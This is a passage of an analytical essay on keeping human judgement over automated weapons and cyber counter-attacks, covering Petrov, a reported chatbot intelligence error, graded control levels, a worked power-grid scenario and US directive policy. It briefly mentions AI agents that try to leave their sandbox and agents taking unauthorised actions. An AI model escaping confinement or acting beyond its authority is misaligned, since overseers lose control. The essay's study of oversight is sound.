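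Petrov did not know why the alarm had sounded, though investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. But he could give reasons for disbelieving the alarm: an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, the warning system was new, and the staff who watched the satellite images had seen nothing. He later admitted that he had never been certain.

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have somebody like Petrov in mind. Petrov is a slightly misleading model. He is famous because the alarm was false, and an officer who acted on the same doubts during a real attack would have delayed his country's response by several minutes. Others would also have had to decide whether to launch after Petrov made his judgment, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. His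 case does show that a person can have good reasons to reject a machine's output without an explanation of how the machine produced it.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

An incident in the spring of 2026 had elements of both the Patriot and the Petrov cases. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

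According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises the CNN report, an analyst in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. One source said it had "almost started a war".

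The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. If the account is right, several people approved or passed on the claim without adding independent evidence. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation from outside, but in the odds calculation above, each of them would have contributed a factor of 1, leaving the odds unchanged.

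Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The standard format probably made the problem worse in this case, because it removed the signs that would have prompted somebody to ask about the source.

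But people also stopped the operation. To do that, they needed to look at the intelligence behind the chatbot's answer, but didn't need to know how the chatbot worked. They had enough time to check the intelligence before anyone boarded.

### What a person can do without understanding the machine

A person who cannot explain a system's output may still be able to wait, look for other evidence, refuse approval, or take responsibility for the result. This is the best reply to the view that human approval is only a formality.

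Waiting can help even if the person learns nothing more, because the situation may change. A minute's delay would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would be fatal if the missile were real, so the value of waiting depends on what else the defender can do.

Refusing a strike also requires less knowledge than approving one. An official must show that the target is the attacker and that nothing milder would work to justify a strike, but serious doubt about either may be enough to justify holding back. A human decision is therefore better at preventing wrong strikes than at supplying reasons for right ones. The advantage is smaller in close defence, where holding fire may also kill people.

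People can also notice context, as in the earlier example of the bathing enemy soldier. In 1983, Petrov's warning system registered five missile launches, but he expected a nuclear war to begin with many more. A programmer could add a rule about small attacks, but only after thinking of that case. But context also helped to mislead the crew of the Vincennes, who knew that they were in a battle and that Iranian fighters used the airport.

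In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published in October, Ramos (2026) makes a soldier's case for human judgement. The essay begins with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos concedes in the title that people with judgement also make terrible mistakes.

Responsibility is the hardest of these contributions to assess. An official who knows she will have to answer for a strike may check more carefully, and the victims have somebody to question. She can take responsibility for relying on the system without being able to explain it, much as a surgeon can be responsible for using a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. But the surgeon has trial results, the patient's history and usually some time, which the official may not have.

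If an operator has no such basis for a decision, naming her as the responsible person may only shift the blame to her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, instead of the people who bought the system, set its threshold and decided how many alerts she would face. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that accountability cannot rest on an operator's final click under fire.

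War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further, arguing that adding a human sometimes produces worse results and that the illusion of control can distract people from other solutions. The Vincennes case supports the first claim. The Chinese ship case gives some support to the second, since a chain of human readers may have made the report look safer than it was. These are reasons to ask what a particular reviewer can do, rather than to give up on human review.

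### Where human review has worked

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the central issue is whether an AI system's users can exercise appropriate judgement, as well as whether the system is free from bias. The evidence suggests that these users need four things.

Time is the most obvious factor, but extra time seems to help only if the person can use it to find something out. The Patriot crew had about a minute, while the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had long enough to read the report again. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew and still made a fatal mistake. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* also took longer without becoming better at rejecting wrong advice.

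That makes independent information at least as important. Petrov could ask the people watching the satellite images. The Patriot crew lacked the communications equipment that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly, and their one separate check, the electronic challenge, failed. The experiments also suggest that independent information matters. The cadets could usually recognise the aircraft themselves, and explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Skill is a kind of independent information, because an analyst who could have done the task alone has something to compare with the machine's answer.

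A second display adds no independent evidence if it draws on the same sensor as the first, and having three officers read the same alert doesn't add any either. For a cyber counter-attack, independent evidence might come from the owner of the damaged system, an internet provider or the country where the server is located. Most of this evidence takes minutes or hours to obtain.

People must also have few enough decisions to make that they can use the time and information available to them. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. That report is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts that operators had only seconds for each target were probably incorrect, and that the system's use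 reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the main fault lay in the commanders' rules, and more attentive operators could have done little to correct it.

The American strikes on Iran raise the same question. On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data, and that the school was one of about 1,000 targets struck that day. A person could catch this kind of error by checking a recent photograph, but is much less likely to look for one when there are so many targets.

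*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security centre where researchers found that analysts spent much of their time collecting the same kinds of evidence from separate systems. The researchers built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts the report, while the analyst still decides what to do about the alert. They first used it in their own work, then offered it for four months to experienced analysts, who could choose whether to use it. The stakes are lower here, since analysts in such a centre mostly handle routine alerts and their mistakes seldom harm another country. But the assistant makes the number of alerts more manageable while leaving the judgement to analysts, provided that they still examine some of the evidence themselves.

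The last requirement is the authority to refuse, for which there is less evidence. In the aircraft experiments, participants could reject the advice without having to justify themselves to a superior. An officer who wrongly overrules a system that her service has spent billions on may face an inquiry, but if she wrongly follows it, she can blame the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. That error is the organisation's, and training the operator to be sceptical will not correct it.

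Petrov disobeyed instructions to base his decision on the computer's readings. He said his superiors praised him at first, but they then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

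## Ways to keep a human decision in a fast response

Deeks and colleagues propose dividing an automated cyber response between the machine and people. The machine would take only the minimum action needed to stop the attack, alert someone, and go no further until a human can evaluate the situation. Any wider counter-offensive would wait at a human decision point until political and military leaders decided whether to proceed.

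The first stage requires much less knowledge than the second, because a defender blocking traffic has to know that it is doing harm but not who sent it. Deeks and colleagues note that a state that cannot attribute an attack may still be entitled to halt it, but perhaps not to go further, even if a stronger response would otherwise be proportionate. A state that waits in the first seconds therefore seldom gives up a strike that it could have justified.

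Deeks and colleagues describe their proposal in two ways, one stricter than the other. In one passage, they want machines to keep to minimal defensive actions "rather than allowing for counter-offensives". In another, they accept that self-defence may sometimes need counter-operations that act faster than people and cause damage, if these have "the lowest possible effect necessary" to halt the attack. Under the second version, a machine could disable a computer abroad without a human decision if nothing less damaging would stop the attack. The stricter version is much easier to build because a short fixed rule can enforce it.

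### When the mildest step does harm

Even a minimal response can hurt people. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and held them for ransom. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed closed for about five days, and many petrol stations ran dry. A defence that disconnected the pipeline at every serious alarm would cause such shutdowns more often, sometimes because of false alarms.

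One answer is to let the machine act alone only where a mistake would do little harm and somebody could quickly undo it. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss the attack would cause while a person decides, and W the harm that a mistaken response would do before the person could reverse it. If the response would prevent the whole loss, acting at once is better when

p > W / (W + L).

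Suppose an attack on a power company would do 40 units of damage while a person decides how to respond. If wrongly blocking one address would do 1 unit of damage, the machine should block it without waiting once the chance of a real attack passes about 2 per cent. The threshold rises to 33 per cent for cutting the control centre off from its substations, if doing that wrongly would do 20 units of damage, and to 91 per cent for wiping a server abroad, if doing that wrongly would do 400.

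The harm from a wrong response, W, stays small if a person can undo the step, because the harm largely ends when she does. W is larger for a step like wiping a disk, which can't be undone. W is also easier to estimate on the defender's own network, because the defender has some idea of what that network supports but almost none of what depends on a stranger's server. If nobody can estimate W, the designer cannot calculate a threshold, and the sensible rule is to require a person's approval however high the score.

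### Limits set in advance

A commander can also decide beforehand which kinds of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. The system then acts on its own within those limits and stops when it reaches them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, think such limits are rarely enough. They criticise a Dutch government position that people can exercise control while planning an attack. They accept that this may work for a bridge that planners have found on a map, but say it works badly for targets that turn up later. They think it works worst for weapons that circle for a long time looking for a target, because civilians may arrive after the commander has moved on to other tasks.

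They compare two ways of using guided missiles. In the first, an operator orders a salvo to destroy a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A human plainly chose those targets. In the second, the operator marks out a "kill box" and a missile attacks any suitable target it finds inside. They say a link is missing here between the person's decision and what the missile hits. Britain's Brimstone missile could work in the second way, but this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target by laser.

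The objection that advance approval is too general is even stronger in the cyber case. A permission to disable any server that attacks the power grid works like a kill box that covers nearly every computer in the world. Limiting the permission to certain countries helps little, because a single machine in a data centre may serve a bank, a school and a clinic. Limits work much better on the defender's own equipment, where engineers can list each computer the system may disconnect and test the effects of disconnecting it.

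Something outside the system should enforce the limits, especially if the system could find ways around a written instruction. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, for example, confines each AI agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave.

### Control graded by weapon and situation

Amoroso and Tamburrini want to replace the search for one rule with a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

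| Level | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Normally |
| 3 | Approves or refuses a target that a program has selected | Targets fixed during planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Watches and can abort | Purely defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome |
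| 5 | Nothing after switching the system on | Not acceptable, unless very tight limits let people trace each target back to a human choice |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception to the first two levels. The "if-then" rules would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns, loiters or moves in a swarm would be more likely to fall under level 1 or 2.

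Setting different levels of human control seems more useful than a single requirement for all weapons, which would either permit too much or forbid guns that defend ships from missiles. But the fourth level relies on a person being able to abort the attack, which is hardly possible when a missile is three seconds away. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they suggest special displays for split-second defences, with colours to show how closely an object resembles a known projectile. The Phalanx ship-defence gun is acceptable mainly because it normally shoots at missiles over water.

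The scale was designed for weapons that fire, but it also applies fairly well to cyber defence. Blocking traffic resembles a shield, so level 4 would be enough. An automatic counter-attack would need level 1 or 2, because a learned system would pick a target in unknown civilian surroundings, which counts against it on all three grounds.

### Alarms that also stop the exchange

To prevent runaway exchanges, Deeks and colleagues suggest a trigger that alerts humans when an automatic defence and another system begin rapidly escalating attacks on each other.

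The alarm has to restrict the system as well as alert a person, for instance by limiting it to blocking until a person lifts the restriction. With an alert alone, the person would act too late. In the earlier example of two states whose systems answered each other ten rounds a second, someone who needed two minutes to react would step in after 1,200 rounds.

An adversary that learned what sets off the alarm could exploit such a pause by triggering the alarm deliberately and then attacking, knowing that nothing would strike back for several minutes. This is a real drawback, but a limited one if blocking and disconnecting continue during the pause. The attacker gains a few minutes without retaliation, which most attackers who hide behind other people's computers already have.

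### Records, and law in a form software can check

Amoroso and Tamburrini also discuss a 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann for treaty members to keep "records of each engagement". A treaty organisation could ask for a record if it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. States would also tell each other which weapons they were operating at a lower level of human control, and on what grounds.

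Few governments would hand over a cyber defence log, since it would help attackers get in. They could still give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would let others check whether any log the government produced later had been altered.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a far more ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The paper argues that an organisation's own controls can determine what an AI agent can access, but not under whose authority it acts. Under AULA, a registry would tie every agent to a named legal person, such as a company. Each agent would carry a legal instrument, written partly in code and cryptographically attached to it. Whenever the agent acted, software would check the act against that instrument and against the legislation and court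 decisions then in force. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority through what the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

Blycha and colleagues include autonomous weapons in their definition of an agent, and they discuss treating a military mission plan as one of these instruments. For an automated defence, the registry would show whose act a response was, a question that otherwise goes unanswered in committees. They also argue that people who deploy such agents cannot use unpredictability as an excuse, because published incidents have made unauthorised actions part of the foreseeable risk. Buchan takes a similar view of states.

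The scheme is less useful for judging whether a strike is lawful, because "necessary" and "proportionate" are no easier to put into code than in any other system. If another AI model interprets these terms, the part meant to supply the legal reasons becomes opaque again. Hostile states would also have to trust whoever ran the registry, and an attacker would be unlikely to register. The paper lists actors outside the framework and defence use among its limits, and leaves testing with real data as an open question.

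### An intrusion at a power company

An invented case shows how several of these designs would fit together. At two in the morning, somebody logs in to a power company's maintenance system with an engineer's real password. The connection comes from a server at a hospital in a third country. The company's control centre runs 40 substations, each supplying 12,000 homes, and the intruder has already hidden a program on its main computer. (In December 2015 attackers who had got into three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers.)

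A neural network scores the traffic for signs of attack. A short fixed rule then decides which of the network's proposed actions go through.

| Time | What happens and what the machine does | What the duty engineer sees | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The login scores 0.41, below the threshold of 0.9. The machine only watches. | Nothing | Address, account, score, software version |
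| 4 s | The intruder opens a breaker and 12,000 homes go dark. The score reaches 0.93. The machine blocks the hospital's address and suspends the account. | Which breaker opened, what the machine blocked, and a button to undo it | The traffic, and the rule that allowed the block |
| 9 s | The hidden program opens a second breaker. The machine cuts the link that carries commands to the substations, but keeps the one that reports their condition. | A second alert and two facts to check: whether the account's owner logged in, and whether anyone ordered the switching | Evidence that blocking had failed before the machine went further |
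| 10 s | No more breakers open. The machine has reached its limit and stops. | A list of what nobody knows yet, starting with who controls the hospital's server | The time at which it stopped, and any action it proposed but could not take |
| 70 s | The engineer telephones the account's owner, who is at home in bed. She confirms the disconnection. | The effect of her decision | The call, the entries she opened, her decision and her reasons |

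The machine is right to wait at 0.41, because an engineer visiting a relative in that hospital might have logged in from there. At 9 seconds, it is right to disconnect without waiting for the engineer's approval. The hidden program opens a breaker every five seconds, so by the time she approved, 14 substations would have lost power, cutting off 168,000 homes instead of 24,000.

If the machine cuts the command link and a storm brings down a line that night, the company cannot reroute power from the control centre and must send a crew by road. The company should approve this step beforehand only if it has tested how long the substations can run safely on their local controls (for example, four hours). Cutting the reporting link as well would prevent the engineer from seeing what is happening at the substations, so the fixed rule does not allow the machine to do that alone.

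The engineer might be asleep or busy. If the disconnection ended automatically after 15 minutes, the intruder could wait it out. A better design passes the alert to the shift manager after two minutes and then to a national cyber centre, and keeps the link down until one of them decides.

In this example the engineer calls the national centre after four minutes, and the centre reaches the hospital after eleven. The hospital's technicians explain that the same server holds the medication records of 300 patients. By the 26th minute they have removed the intruder without taking the records offline. Crews close both breakers by hand within the hour.

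The intruder could have used those 26 minutes to delete traces or move to another hijacked server. But the hospital still has its logs, which may show where the intruder connected from. The government can study them in the morning and then decide whether to act against anyone.

### The same night with an automatic counter-attack

Now suppose the company's defence connects to a military system that disables the source of any attack scoring above 0.9. Everything happens as before until the fourth second, when the machine blocks the hospital's address and at the same time sends a command that wipes the server.

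The server fails at six seconds, but the second breaker still opens at nine seconds because the program that opens it is on the company's own computer. The machine cuts the command link and the attack stops, but the same 24,000 homes are without power, so the strike has not prevented any outages.

The medication records vanish from the hospital's screens. Nurses work from memory and paper, and for nine hours the hospital turns ambulances away, including one with a stroke patient who has to travel 40 minutes further. The wiped disk also held the best evidence of who the intruder was. The government there can clearly see only that another state has attacked a hospital.

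| What others would ask | Machine stopped at its own network | Machine also struck the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an armed attack? | The government need not prove one to disconnect its own equipment. | It would have to argue that one open breaker, at four seconds, was enough. |
| Who was responsible? | It can investigate before accusing anyone. | It knew only where the traffic came from. |
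| Would anything milder have worked? | The log shows that blocking failed and disconnecting succeeded. | The machine struck before it could tell, and disconnecting turned out to be enough. |
| What harm did the response do? | The company lost remote control of its substations for under an hour. | It shut a hospital's records, and nobody had checked what the server did. |
| Who can give reasons for this case? | The engineer, and later ministers if they go further | Nobody, though officials can say why they connected the system |

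As with MonsterMind, replacing the neural network with a readable rule would not improve the answers in the right-hand column.

The counter-attack would be easier to justify if the intruder had sent every command live from the hospital's server, the company's block had failed, and disconnecting the substations would by itself have caused a blackout. A strike at four seconds might then have kept 39 substations running. Deeks and colleagues' looser passage would seem to allow such a strike, though suspending the server for a few minutes would fit the passage better than wiping it.

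Even then, governments could agree on a better response in peacetime. A defence could send an automatic request to the hospital's internet provider to cut the one connection, under terms both countries had already accepted. The people who wrote those terms could exempt medical systems or require a call first. The arrangement would fail where a country refused to join, and an attacker would prefer to route its traffic through such a country.

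### The American directive

The best-known official policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase does not require a human in the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2018 American paper to the United Nations that argued against applying a fixed, "one-size-fits-all" level of judgement in every context. An officer who sets a weapon's targets, area and duration before switching it on may be exercising enough judgement. The directive therefore allows most of the designs above and quite a lot of autonomy.

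Under the 2023 text of DoD Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and must otherwise stop or ask the operator. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules, highlights the duty to test weapons and to let people intervene if one starts behaving in unintended ways. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), written for the department, reports that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt.

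None of this covers the automatic counter-attack on the hospital. The 2012 directive excluded autonomous cyber systems. Deeks and colleagues observe that this left the American military less constrained in building cyber weapons that might act in automated self-defence. The 2023 version kept the exclusion, now worded as autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The directive would therefore require senior approval for a drone that fired on the hospital's server room by itself, but not for software that wiped the same server. The law of war and other American rules on cyber operations still apply to such software, but much of the American policy is secret.

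Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well the approval process works. The Department of Defense described its commitment to being a "transparent global leader" in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Nine months later, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The internal review may be thorough, but a foreign government that asked whether a particular weapon had gone through it would get no answer.

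### The 2026 rewrite

In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the 2023 directive within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what would reduce the danger if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a narrower update to address persistent disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's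 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

A supplier can also use its contract to keep a person in the decision, but this protection is apparently weak when the customer is a government that insists on "any lawful use". The same article describes how the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

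NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting guide that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The guide expects a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

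A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be accurate, since the guide describes the future and the official described the present. How much human involvement the official's statement guarantees depends on which decisions count as critical. For example, people might not consider an automated cyber response critical until it affected a hospital.

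### What other official principles say about records

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this with Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. It also notes that 42 states backed the stronger phrase "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. Under all three standards, someone still has to decide what is appropriate or meaningful in a response that lasts four seconds.

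NATO has a separate principle of explainability and traceability, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for reviewing and validating them. The US Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles also include "traceable". Under this principle, methods, data sources and design documents should be auditable so that the department's staff understand the technology. Britain's 2022 principles use the word "understanding" instead, which is consistent with Britain later wanting to remove "traceable" from the UN text.

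These principles mostly concern how people build and check a system. They would help an auditor find out which data trained the power company's detector and who approved it. They do not clearly require the company or the military to record what the machine detected at the fourth second, which milder steps it had tried, or what a person knew when she let it continue. A declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023 and since endorsed by more than fifty states, similarly calls for methods and documentation that each state's own defence personnel can audit. None of these texts would give the hospital's government a right to see the log.
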